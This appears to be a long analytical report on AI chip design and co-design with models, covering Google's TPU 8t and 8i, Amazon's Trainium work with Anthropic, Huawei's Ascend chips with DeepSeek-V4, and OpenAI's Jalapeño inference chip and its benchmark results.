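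TPU 8t: 12.6 PFLOP/s ÷ 6,528 GB/s ≈ 1,930 operations per byte

TPU 8i: 10.1 PFLOP/s ÷ 8,601 GB/s ≈ 1,170 operations per byte

Each use of an FP4 weight provides 4 operations per byte, so to keep its compute fully busy, the 8t has to use each weight about 483 times per read from memory, and the 8i about 294 times. Training easily exceeds both numbers, but a chip in decode reaches them only by serving that many people at once.

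The 400 billion FP4 weights of the earlier example model fill 200 GB. The 8i reads them in 23 milliseconds and the 8t in 31, so a single user gets at most 43 tokens a second from the 8i and 33 from the 8t. The 8t can do 25% more arithmetic per second, so it would produce more tokens in total if its memory could hold enough simultaneous requests, but it can't. It has 216 GB, so the weights leave 16 GB for KV caches, or 33 MB for each of 483 requests. The 8i has 288 GB, which leaves 88 GB, or about 300 MB for each of 294 requests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's cache takes 4.9 KB per token, so 33 MB holds a text of 6,700 tokens and 300 MB holds one of about 60,000. DeepSeek-V3's cache takes 70 KB per token, so even the 8i would hold only about 4,300 tokens per request. A serving chip needs memory capacity as much as bandwidth, and it can use both more efficiently when the model compresses its cache.

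The calculation leaves out the time to read the caches. The 8i has 384 MB of on-chip memory, three times as much as the 8t or Ironwood, and data kept there doesn't compete for external bandwidth. Whether a model's working data stays entirely on the chip, as Vahdat claims, depends heavily on the model. Even with nothing else in it, 384 MB holds the cache for about 78,000 tokens of V4-Pro, 5,500 of V3 or 740 of Llama 3.1 405B. Google hasn't published the size of Gemini's cache, so outsiders can't tell how well it fits.

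The special-purpose units also differ. The 8t keeps the SparseCores and has faster units for the small operations between matrix multiplications, so that these overlap with the multiplications instead of delaying them. In the 8i, Google replaced Ironwood's four SparseCores with one Collectives Acceleration Engine. A collective is an operation in which many processors combine their partial results, and decode performs a series of them for every token. According to Gupta and Mugazambi, the engine cuts the on-chip delay of these operations by up to a factor of five. Both chips can run either workload, so if Google misjudged the mix of training and serving, it would lose efficiency but could still use the chips.

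Some of Google's comparisons make the new chips look better than a like-for-like comparison would. Vahdat reports that a pod of 8t chips has nearly three times the computing performance of an Ironwood pod, but this compares 121 exaFLOP/s (121 × 10^18 operations per second) in FP4 with 42.5 in FP8. Gupta and Mugazambi write that FP4 doubles the speed of the 8t's matrix units, which implies about 60 exaFLOP/s in FP8, or 1.4 times Ironwood. Only a model that can compute in FP4 gets the full gain. The 8t also reads memory about 11% more slowly than Ironwood, which is a reasonable trade-off in a chip for pre-training but would be a poor one in a chip for decode. Google's headline figures, up to 2.7 times the training performance per dollar for the 8t and up to 80% more inference performance per dollar for the 8i, are best cases from the seller.

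### Sixteen hops or seven

The 8t, like Ironwood, connects its chips in a three-dimensional torus. This is a grid in which each chip has a direct link to its neighbours and each row wraps around to form a ring. On a ring, the farthest chip is halfway round. In a torus of 8 by 8 by 16, which has 1,024 chips, the longest route is:

8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 16 hops

The 8i uses a layout that Google calls Boardfly. Each board holds four chips, and eight boards form a group with copper cables between every pair of boards. Optical switches connect up to 36 groups, though at most 1,024 chips are active at once. Google puts the longest route at seven hops. If the four chips on a board all have direct links to each other, as Google's diagram indicates, a message needs at most three hops to cross a group (one on the first board, one to the next board, and one on that board). The longest route therefore takes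 three hops in the first group, one to the second group, and three more there.

This matters for a mixture-of-experts model because the experts a token needs may be on any chip in the pod. A layer can't finish until the last of them has sent back its result, so the longest route limits its speed. A model with 60 such layers sends each token out and back 60 times, which in the worst case takes 1,920 hops in the torus and 840 in Boardfly. Google doesn't publish the delay per hop. If it were half a microsecond, the hops would take about 1 millisecond per token in the torus and 0.4 in Boardfly. A user receiving 40 tokens a second wouldn't notice the difference, but at 1,000 tokens a second, the total time available for each token is 1 millisecond.

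Long routes also use up bandwidth. A message between two chips in this torus makes eight hops on average, so it occupies eight links. Google doubled the bandwidth of each 8i chip's links to 19.2 terabits per second, and shorter routes let those links carry more messages. The resulting improvement in delay is up to 50% for workloads that communicate a lot, according to Gupta and Mugazambi.

The torus is still a good choice for the 8t. Dense training mostly exchanges data between neighbouring chips, in large blocks that engineers can schedule in advance. The wiring per chip in a torus also stays constant as the pod grows, which lets Google put 9,600 chips in one 8t pod.

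DeepSeek dealt with slow network links by restricting which experts each token could use. Google left that choice unrestricted and rebuilt the network instead, which only a company that designs its own network can do.

### What Anthropic brings to Trainium

Amazon's chips come from Annapurna Labs, its chip-design subsidiary. In 2024 Amazon announced that Anthropic had made Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, its main training partner, and that the two companies would develop the hardware and software for Amazon's Trainium chips together. By April 2026 they were working more closely. Amazon says that Anthropic's feedback from training Claude shapes the next generation of chips. The two engineering teams are in contact almost daily about subjects ranging from low-level optimisation to the architecture of future chips.

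Anthropic thus contributes in three ways. It runs workloads at the largest scale, which exposes bottlenecks that small tests miss. It helps tune the software, which presumably includes writing kernels, since it has a team for them. It also tells Annapurna what later models will need, early enough to affect the design. Amazon doesn't identify any feature of a Trainium chip that exists because Anthropic asked for it, so although Anthropic has a way to influence the design, it is unclear from Amazon's account how much difference this has made.

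The chips themselves show only faint signs of co-design. By Amazon's specifications, a Trainium2 chip performs about 1,300 trillion FP8 operations per second and reads memory at 2.9 TB/s. Trainium3, launched in December 2025, reaches about 2,500 trillion and 4.9 TB/s. Nvidia's B200 is much faster, at 4,500 trillion and 8 TB/s, but its balance between arithmetic and memory is similar. At peak, Trainium2 performs about 450 operations per byte read and Trainium3 about 510, against 560 for the B200 and 590 for the older H100. Amazon's chips have slightly more memory bandwidth relative to arithmetic, which helps decode and reinforcement learning, but Trainium3's ratio is only about 9% below the B200's. Amazon promotes Trainium mainly on price. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, promises high performance at a much lower cost, but gave no figure in the April announcement.

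Amazon promised that Trainium3 would have more than four times the computing power and nearly four times the memory bandwidth of the previous generation, Fortune (2025) reported at its launch. These multiples compare whole servers. A Trainium3 server connects up to 144 chips, compared with 64 in a Trainium2 server, and a single Trainium3 chip has about 1.9 times the speed and 1.7 times the bandwidth of a Trainium2 chip. Connecting more chips does help mixtures of experts, but it improves the network more than the chip.

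Project Rainier, a cluster that Amazon built with Anthropic, has nearly half a million Trainium2 chips, which Anthropic uses to train and run Claude. *Anthropic进入定制AI芯片研发阶段，三星、微软等成为潜在合作伙伴* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that Claude was running on more than a million Trainium2 chips in total by the end of 2025. Amazon's April announcement doesn't include a total for Trainium2 or a number for Trainium3, but Amazon expected a significant amount of Trainium3 capacity to come online during 2026.

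In the same announcement, Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. It will secure up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity on chips from Trainium2 to Trainium4, with an option to buy later generations. Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion later, on top of an earlier $8 billion.

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing are better evidence of its spending than a press release, because a company is legally liable for false statements in such a filing. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), an article in the newsletter Second Order, reports a minimum of $110.0 billion for Amazon from May 2026 to April 2036. If Anthropic spends less, it has to pay the difference. But the minimum covers all of Anthropic's spending on AWS, and the reports don't give Trainium's share.

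### Owning both sides or advising a supplier

Google and Amazon each design chips with a leading AI lab, but the two labs have different influence over the design. DeepMind is part of Google, which decides what to build. Anthropic is a separate company that advises Amazon, and Amazon makes the decisions. Huxiu reports that Amazon also keeps the chip's intellectual property and control over manufacturing.

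The difference matters most for sharing information. A chip designer needs to know what models will look like in two or three years, and that is among the most valuable secrets a laboratory has. DeepMind has little reason to hide its plans from Google's chip team, but Anthropic has reason to be careful with Amazon, which sells its own AI models. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its competitors as well as its suppliers. They might give priority to their own computing needs, and they might learn enough about Anthropic's requirements to help them compete. Co-design makes the second risk worse, because the most useful feedback for a chip designer is a description of the next model.

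Ownership also allows larger changes. Google could redesign the network, the on-chip memory and the compiler together, and it could plan a separate serving chip years in advance because it runs the services that would use it. A supplier like Amazon has to balance the needs of different customers. Amazon says that more than 100,000 customers use Trainium. In February 2026, Amazon and OpenAI announced that OpenAI would spend a further $100 billion on AWS over eight years and use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Amazon probably gives Anthropic's requests a lot of weight, but it now has a second leading lab to satisfy.

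Google relies on Broadcom, an American chip company, to turn its TPU designs into circuits that a factory can make. It also sells TPU capacity to outsiders, including Anthropic. According to Sean, Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion up to July 2033, more than it has promised Amazon, and expects to buy a further $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031. Huxiu describes Anthropic as a TPU customer with no part in the design. If that is right, Anthropic is spending at least as much on chips designed around a rival's models as on chips it helped to shape, and supply and price evidently matter to it as much as influence over the design.

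Google bears the loss if the 8i doesn't suit the models of 2028, but customers also bear the cost of a wrong forecast. If Trainium4 doesn't suit Claude, Anthropic can move work to the other chips it uses, but it still owes Amazon the minimum payment.

Outsiders can check only some of these claims. The hop counts follow from the geometry of the networks, the roofline figures follow from the published specifications, and the spending commitments are in a securities filing. The rest depends on the companies' statements, including those about DeepMind's part in the TPU, the reasons Vahdat gives for its specifications, the gains in performance per dollar, the almost daily contact between Anthropic and Annapurna, and the number of chips in Project Rainier. Google and Amazon both profit from the impression that their chips and models fit together unusually well. Neither has published a test that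 would show this, such as a comparison of one model's speed on a chip with and without the feature designed for it.

### Anthropic's own chip team

On 5 August 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was building a team to design its own chips. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude*, the company plans to design the hardware and its models together so that Claude runs faster and more efficiently. Reuters had reported in April that Anthropic was considering its own chips, and later reports described talks with Samsung about manufacturing them. Anthropic also hired Clive Chan, who had helped to build OpenAI's chip programme. Later in August, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026) reported that Amir Salek, who founded Google's chip group in 2013 and led the development of the first TPU, was joining Anthropic's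 computing team.

The job listing suggests how the team will work. Anthropic wants engineers who have personally contributed to a chip that reached production. They will work on co-design with the inference, performance, kernels and infrastructure teams, and help test the first samples. Anthropic now has these conversations with Annapurna, but the new team will have them inside the company, without a competitor involved.

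SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) predicts that the chip will be for inference, like OpenAI's Jalapeño, because running models is often an AI company's largest infrastructure expense. Anthropic has not said what the chip will do. According to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic builds custom AI chip team amid hardware shortages*, it also gave no timetable and didn't say whether it would manufacture the chips itself.

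Money is not the obstacle to Anthropic designing its own AI chip. Industry sources put the cost of designing an advanced one at around $500 million. Sean reports that Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so the design would cost about 5% of one quarter's bill. Manufacturing costs far more, but if Anthropic didn't make its own chips, it would have to buy them and pay the supplier's margin too.

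Time is a harder limit. If a chip takes two to three years from the first forecast to the data centre, one that Anthropic began in 2026 would arrive in 2028 or 2029. A nine-month design phase like Jalapeño's would bring the date forward, but testing and mass production would still follow. Anthropic says that hardware from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD will remain central to its growth, and its minimum payments to Amazon run until 2036. Even if the project succeeds, Anthropic will keep advising Annapurna for years while designing its own competitor to Trainium.

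## What has co-design with Huawei's Ascend chips achieved?

US export controls cut the Chinese electronics company Huawei off from the most advanced chip factories and restrict its supply of high-bandwidth memory, constraints that Google and Amazon do not face. Each of its Ascend accelerators is therefore much weaker than Nvidia's best chip. Huawei makes up for this by linking hundreds of chips through a fast network and tailoring models and kernels to them. It has trained a very large model of its own on Ascend, and it worked with DeepSeek so that DeepSeek-V4 would run on Ascend from the day of its release. There is good evidence that Ascend chips can run leading models, but little evidence that any DeepSeek model was trained entirely on them.

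### The chips and their software

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's flagship from 2024, has two identical silicon dies in one package. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper by Huawei's engineers, describes its design. Each die has 24 cube cores, which multiply matrices, and 48 vector cores, which do the smaller operations in between. The chip computes in 16-bit formats and in INT8, which stores 8-bit whole numbers, but it has no units for FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format. Its cores are SIMD, meaning that one instruction applies the same operation to a whole row of numbers. This is efficient for regular work but awkward when a program has to pick out scattered numbers.

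CANN is Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. It has a driver, a runtime that manages memory and launches kernels, and libraries of ready-made kernels. Its graph engine compiles a whole model at once and fuses operations, much as XLA does for TPUs. An adapter runs models written in PyTorch, a widely used AI framework. Programmers write new kernels in Ascend C. Each kernel needs one part that runs on the chip and another that runs on the host CPU and plans how to split up the data.

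The next generation, the Ascend 950, corrects several of the 910C's weaknesses. According to Huawei, it can also work in the GPU style, with many threads that each handle their own data. It fetches memory in pieces of 128 bytes instead of 512, which wastes less bandwidth on scattered data. Its interconnect is 2.5 times as fast, at 2 TB/s, and it has FP8 and FP4 units. But Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists its speed as only 1 PFLOP/s in FP8, less than a quarter of the B200's and below the roughly 1.5 PFLOP/s that the 910C reaches in INT8.

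Huawei sells the same 950 die with two kinds of memory that it designed itself. The 950PR, for prefill and recommendation, has 128 GB at 1.6 TB/s, and the 950DT, for decode and training, has 144 GB at 4 TB/s. Under the roofline model, an FP8 workload needs at least 625 operations per byte of memory traffic to reach peak compute on the PR, and 250 on the DT. Google split its eighth TPU generation along similar lines but designed two different chips. Changing only the memory is cheaper and reserves the scarce fast memory for the version that handles decode.

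### Many weak chips on one network

Huawei compensates for weak chips mainly with the CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 of its 910C chips and 192 CPUs into what it calls a supernode. The machine fills 16 racks, four of which hold only network switches. Each eight-chip server connects directly to all 112 switches in those four racks, so any two servers can communicate through a single switch. Huawei reports that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, and that communicating between servers adds less than a microsecond of delay.

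The obvious comparison is with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 GPUs. The figures below come from *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* in Tom's Hardware, which reproduces an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Peak speed in a 16-bit format | 300 PFLOP/s | 180 PFLOP/s | 1.7 |
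| Memory | 49.2 TB | 13.8 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |

Each Huawei chip delivers about 780 trillion FLOP/s, against 2,500 trillion for Nvidia's. The whole system uses 2.3 times as much power per FLOP as Nvidia's. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in the SemiAnalysis article itself, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, give slightly worse ratios of 4.1 for total power and 2.5 for power per FLOP. They argue that the extra power use matters little in China, which has plenty of electricity but is short of silicon. But Huawei's system also uses more silicon than Nvidia's, with 768 dies and 3,072 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or eight stacks per chip.

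The network needs 6,912 optical transceivers, because copper cables can't span 16 racks at that speed. Patel and colleagues note that Nvidia announced a similar system of 256 GPUs in 2022 but never put it into production, because the optics made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

This design helps when the system runs a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek restricted which experts V3 could choose, to reduce traffic over the slow links between its H800 servers. On CloudMatrix, Huawei spread the experts of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with V3's structure, over 320 dies with one expert on each, and let tokens move freely between them. Huawei also converted the model from FP8 to INT8 and found its accuracy on 16 benchmarks comparable to that of DeepSeek's own service.

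In Huawei's tests, each 910C processed 6,688 tokens a second in prefill and generated 1,943 in decode, while every user waited less than 50 milliseconds per token. DeepSeek reported 4,026 and 1,850 for each H800, excluding prompts it had already cached. Huawei ran a controlled test with prompts of about 4,000 tokens, while DeepSeek was serving its own users, but the result still suggests that a 910C is about as useful as an H800 for this model. Generating tokens faster for each user greatly reduces throughput. When Huawei cut the wait to 15 milliseconds, output fell to 538 tokens a second, and each chip served about eight users at once instead of about 97.

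### A model shaped for the chip

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei's Pangu team trained a mixture of experts with 718 billion weights on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The team first trained small models of about 20 billion weights to settle the basic design, and found that 256 experts did better than 64 or 128 while 512 added little. It then chose the full model's shape by simulating the training and inference speed of about 10,000 larger configurations on the Ascend 910B, the 910C's predecessor. When the team checked the simulator against real runs, the simulator predicted 15.5 seconds for a training step of the full model that took 17.2. That error should affect all candidates about equally.

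The winner has 61 layers and represents each token as a list of 7,680 numbers. One of the seven runners-up had 61 layers, 256 experts and lists of 7,168 numbers, which is the shape of DeepSeek-V3. So the search ended up close to a model designed for Nvidia's chips, only about 7% wider. The team gives three reasons why the winning shape suits Ascend:

- A wider model does more arithmetic for each byte it moves, and the chip has a lot of arithmetic relative to its bandwidth.
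- The cube core multiplies blocks of 16 by 16 numbers, so the team made every dimension a multiple of 256, which still divides evenly after it splits the matrices across chips.
- The extra layers for multi-token prediction can raise the total from 61 to 64, which gives the team more ways to balance the work among the groups of chips that process the model in sequence, and so reduces idle time.

The first reason explains the choice between the two widths, and in the simulation the narrower models were 4% to 25% slower. The second reason doesn't distinguish them, because 7,168 is also a multiple of 256.

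Most of the gain came from software. The team sent data between servers in one stage and passed it on inside each server in a second, so that most of the traffic used the fast local links. It recomputed some activations instead of storing them and temporarily moved others to the host's memory. With these changes, the model's arithmetic used 30.0% of the chips' peak speed, up from 18.9% for a baseline on about 4,000 chips. Total throughput rose from 0.61 to 1.46 million tokens a second. The additional chips contributed a factor of about 1.5, and better use of each chip contributed a factor of about 1.6.

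Huawei says the finished model performs about as well as DeepSeek-R1. If so, Ascend chips can train a model close to the Chinese frontier of early 2025, including the pre-training. But the scale was modest. At 1.46 million tokens a second, the cluster would need about 250 days to process the 32 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Flash.

### Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro further on Ascend

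A larger model has since gone through part of its training on Ascend. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute took DeepSeek's finished V4-Pro and further trained all 1.6 trillion of its weights on 910C chips to specialise it in operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and logistics. The research group included Huawei and used at least 1,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, which cites the Shenzhen government. The training raised the model's average score on the team's operations research tests from 70.2% to 77.3%. But this was post-training, which takes far less computing than building the model in the first place.

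The team began with an openly available recipe for training V4-Pro on Ascend, which used only 11.67% of the chips' peak speed. The team found that ordinary matrix multiplications kept the cube cores 85 to 95% busy. V4's sparse attention used the chip much less efficiently, because it picks a few entries out of a long text and so reads scattered data. It took about a quarter of the computing time, and the chip's vector units were calculating for only about a tenth of that time. Features such as the four parallel lists of V4's hyper-connections also broke down into long chains of tiny operations. A single training step launched more than 200,000 kernels, and 58% finished in under 20 microseconds.

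The team raised utilisation to 34.22% by fusing the small operations, rewriting the slow kernels with the help of an AI agent and dividing the model differently among the chips. It had to reject one of DeepSeek's methods, a training schedule that overlaps the traffic between experts with computation. The schedule would have pushed memory use, already as high as 55 GB per die, past the 64 GB limit. It would also have helped little, because the supernode's fast network had cut expert traffic to 14.5% of communication time.

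The 910C is therefore a poor match for V4's attention, even though DeepSeek worked with Huawei on the model's release. The 950 is a better match because its GPU-style threads and smaller memory fetches help with scattered data. Huawei announced these features before V4 came out, so they may reflect lessons from earlier sparse models or from Nvidia.

The evidence on Zhipu, the Chinese laboratory also known as Z.ai, is thin. The Shenzhen team lists Zhipu's GLM-5 among models whose post-training depended on systems built around CUDA or TPUs. This is a passing remark in an introduction and doesn't cover pre-training, so it is only weak evidence that Zhipu still needed foreign chips for its main language models.

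### DeepSeek-V4 on launch day

DeepSeek prepared V4 for Ascend before releasing it in April 2026. Baptista, a Reuters reporter, writes that DeepSeek gave Huawei and other Chinese companies early access to the model but did not share it with US chip makers for tuning, although it had previously worked closely with Nvidia's engineers. Within hours of the release, Huawei announced that its whole range of Ascend supernodes supported V4. TrendForce, a market research firm, says that only Nvidia had previously supported new models on the first day, while other chip makers had usually needed months. Several Chinese companies, including Huawei's rival Cambricon, supported V4 on the first day.

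Huawei's engineers adapted CANN to the model. On the 950, they also used fused kernels and ran several streams of work at once to cut the time that attention spends on arithmetic and memory access. DeepSeek tested its own fused kernel for mixture-of-experts layers on Ascend, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports that it makes work that needs quick responses up to 1.96 times as fast. The paper gives the same figures for Ascend and Nvidia, measured against slower software on the same kind of chip, so they don't show how fast V4 runs on Ascend compared with Nvidia. The version of the kernel that DeepSeek released publicly is for CUDA.

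### Did DeepSeek train V4 on Ascend?

Accounts conflict on which chips were used to train DeepSeek's V4. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek avoided Nvidia's supply chain entirely by training V4 on Ascend chips. According to Baptista, Huawei said only that its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models. The South China Morning Post wrote that cutting-edge Chinese models still relied on advanced US chips for training. DeepSeek's own statement about Ascend, as reported in EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), concerned only inference.

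DeepSeek's technical report doesn't settle the matter directly. It gives the number of training tokens, the learning rates and the batch sizes, but its account of pre-training names no chip and no cluster size, whereas DeepSeek had openly said that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. There are indirect clues, and most of them point to Nvidia:

- DeepSeek describes how it made the backward pass, a step that only training needs, give identical results every time. Each of the GPU's small processors adds up its corrections in a separate buffer. The processors it names are those of an Nvidia GPU.
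- It checks new kernels bit for bit against hand-written CUDA versions, and it refers to "our GPU cluster" when it describes post-training.
- V4's post-training reuses DeepSeek's existing FP8 training software, and the 910C has no FP8 units. The 950 does, but Huawei planned the first version for early 2026 and the version meant for training for the end of the year, too late for a model released in April.

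Huawei also claimed only that its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller model. Because it is trying to sell chips, it would have said so if they had trained all of V4. DeepSeek most likely used Nvidia GPUs for the bulk of the training and Ascend chips for some of V4-Flash's. The report that V4 avoided Nvidia entirely probably confused running the model on Ascend with training it there.

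### A rival ecosystem or a distant second

Some observers conclude that export controls have created the competitor they were meant to prevent. Chinese developers used to rely almost entirely on CUDA, and the controls gave them a reason to do the work of leaving it. Much of that work needs doing only once. After Huawei has a good sparse attention kernel, the next model that uses sparse attention can start from it, and each laboratory that moves improves the software for the others. Huawei has also published its network specification so that other companies can build for it. In Emirates 24/7's *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips*, He Hui of the consultancy Omdia calls V4's support for Ascend a big deal for China's AI industry. On this view, the tripling of utilisation in the Shenzhen project shows how quickly the software gap can close.

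But Ascend has shortages that better software can't fix. Patel and colleagues report that every 910B and 910C that outside investigators had examined by April 2025 contained dies made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which Huawei had obtained through another company. The memory came mostly from Samsung. Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910C chips or about 4,200 CloudMatrix systems. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that with Chinese-made memory alone its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Memory should become less of a bottleneck by 2030, but Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's because Huawei can't use the denser manufacturing processes available to Nvidia.

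The software gap is also larger for training than for inference. A developer can port a model for inference once and then use it for months, but researchers designing a new model try many unusual operations, and each may need a new kernel. Programmers and AI coding tools have far fewer examples to learn from in Ascend C than in CUDA.

The two views are mostly compatible. Export controls have helped produce a working alternative to CUDA for running models, but they also limit how many chips Huawei can make. Ascend remains furthest behind in training because training needs more chips in one place and more flexible software.

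### Supply in late 2026

Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes of 910C chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has the full 384 chips, their combined computing power is about 300 exaFLOP/s in a 16-bit format, the same as 120,000 of the GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 racks. That is a large installation for one company, but small next to Nvidia's sales.

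At the same event, Huawei brought the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters and admitted that it can't make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Its 2025 plan promised a cluster of almost a million chips in 2027, but that target looks doubtful because of memory constraints, based on Epoch's estimates.

Huawei's cloud business scheduled its Ascend 950 service to open in China on 30 September (TechNode, *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service*, 2026) and opened it to overseas customers on 30 November (TechNode, *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets*, 2026). Customers abroad will be able to compare the 950 directly with Nvidia's chips, which should produce measurements that don't come from Huawei or its partners. Fortune (2026) reported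 in April that DeepSeek expected to cut the price of V4-Pro later in the year as production of the 950 grew.

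## Can AI shorten the cycle by designing and programming chips?

AI systems now help develop chips by looking for smaller circuits, arranging blocks on the silicon, checking designs for errors and writing kernels. They do much less after tape-out, when factories make the chips, join them to memory and ship them to data centres that need buildings and power. The time AI can save therefore depends on how much of the cycle is spent on design.

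### A bound on the time saved

Suppose a chip takes 24 months to get from the first forecast of its workload to the data centre, and design takes 9 of those months. If AI makes design s times as fast and changes nothing else, the cycle takes

15 + 9/s months

Doubling the speed of design shortens the cycle by 19%, to 19.5 months. Designing ten times as fast shortens it by 34%, to 15.9 months. Even instant design would leave 15 months, so AI cannot shorten the cycle by more than 37.5% this way.

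The saving grows if AI also shortens the work after tape-out. If programmers spend 3 of the remaining 15 months writing kernels for the new chip and AI halves that time too, the cycle falls to 18 months, a quarter shorter than without AI.

This bound applies to the length of one cycle. New chips can appear more often than that, because companies such as Meta develop several generations at once. The main benefit of a shorter cycle is that designers don't have to guess as far ahead what models will need.

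### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI and Broadcom announced Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, in June 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The chip is for inference only. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed specific expertise.

Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* lists OpenAI's Jalapeño chip with 216 GB of memory at 15.4 TB/s and a peak speed of 13.4 PFLOP/s in FP4, rated at 700 watts. Under the roofline model, the chip needs 870 operations per byte to reach its peak, which means using each FP4 weight about 218 times per read. Google's serving chip, the TPU 8i, needs 294 uses, so Jalapeño has more memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed. Jalapeño's FP8 speed is only 3.4 PFLOP/s, a quarter of its FP4 speed, compared with half on most chips, so OpenAI has evidently bet on models that compute in FP4.

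The chip has 64 slices, each with some cores and its own portion of the memory. The program places weights and KV caches so that cores mostly read from nearby memory, and a separate network combines their partial results. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that the chip multiplies matrices with systolic arrays, as a TPU does, but handles small matrices better.

OpenAI uses the same chips for prefill and decode, whereas Huawei sells a separate version of its Ascend 950 for each. Shan and colleagues explain that the balance between the two phases shifts during the day and has changed greatly as models became agents. With two pools of chips, a surge in one phase leaves the other pool idle. A single pool also avoids sending the KV cache across the network between phases.

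### The benchmark results

In August 2026 OpenAI published its first measurements of Jalapeño in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. The company ran three open models on InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. It compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's GB200 and the newer GB300, both from the Blackwell generation. In the table, Jalapeño's figure comes first in each pair.

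| Model | Nvidia system | Peak tokens per second per kW | Time to complete a request | Fastest output for one user (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 / 44,960 | 1.03 s / 1.80 s | 1,459 / 535 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GB300 | 19,641 / 11,781 | 1.65 s / 5.99 s | 700 / 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 / 11,862 | 1.56 s / 5.31 s | 694 / 182 |

At peak throughput, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the GB200 and GB300. OpenAI calculated this by dividing each chip's throughput by its rated power, which is 1,200 watts for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying the power back in gives throughput per chip. On that measure, Jalapeño handled 11% more tokens than a GB200 on GPT-OSS, but 17% fewer than a GB300 on DeepSeek-R1 and 23% fewer on Kimi K2.5. Work per watt is still a sensible measure for OpenAI because, as Shan and colleagues note,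 the company is limited by data-centre power, not money or floor space.

OpenAI also reports 54 to 104 times the throughput per watt of Nvidia's systems at the highest speed those systems reach. These figures mean little in practice because at that speed the Nvidia system serves a single user, which is the least efficient way to run it.

All the numbers come from OpenAI. Shan and colleagues watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the models answered a set of mathematics questions about as accurately as on Nvidia chips. They did not run the full suite themselves, and they had not seen results on their harder benchmark, AgentX, whose long conversations make KV caches harder to manage. The three models were also less advanced than the best open models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3, for which Nvidia and AMD had already published results.

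Nvidia's Rubin generation is a fairer comparison than Blackwell. Like Jalapeño, it uses HBM4, the latest high-bandwidth memory, and it was already starting to reach customers in August, when OpenAI had only engineering samples. SemiAnalysis had put a Rubin rack at 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of a Blackwell GB200 rack, so a chip can beat Blackwell and still trail Rubin. But when Shan and colleagues compared Jalapeño with Rubin's results from July, Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt and about as many per dollar, even though only the Rubin system used multi-token prediction. The sellers supplied both sets of results, which come from early hardware with immature software. They suggest that Jalapeño is competitive with Rubin on simple requests, which is remarkable for a first chip, but they don't show how it will perform with agents.

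### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI says that Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, possibly the fastest development cycle for any advanced custom chip. Shan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out in November 2025. That puts the start around February 2025 by OpenAI's count and around July 2024 by SemiAnalysis's. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI spent those seven months recruiting and choosing an approach, but Shan and colleagues write that design work had already begun in mid-2024.

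How impressive the result is depends on the starting point. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives 1.5 to 2 years as the usual time to design a custom chip from scratch. Nine months is at most half that, but 16 months is only slightly faster. Google needed 15 months for the first TPU without such AI tools, but that chip was much simpler. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) says the designers left out special support for sparse models to save time.

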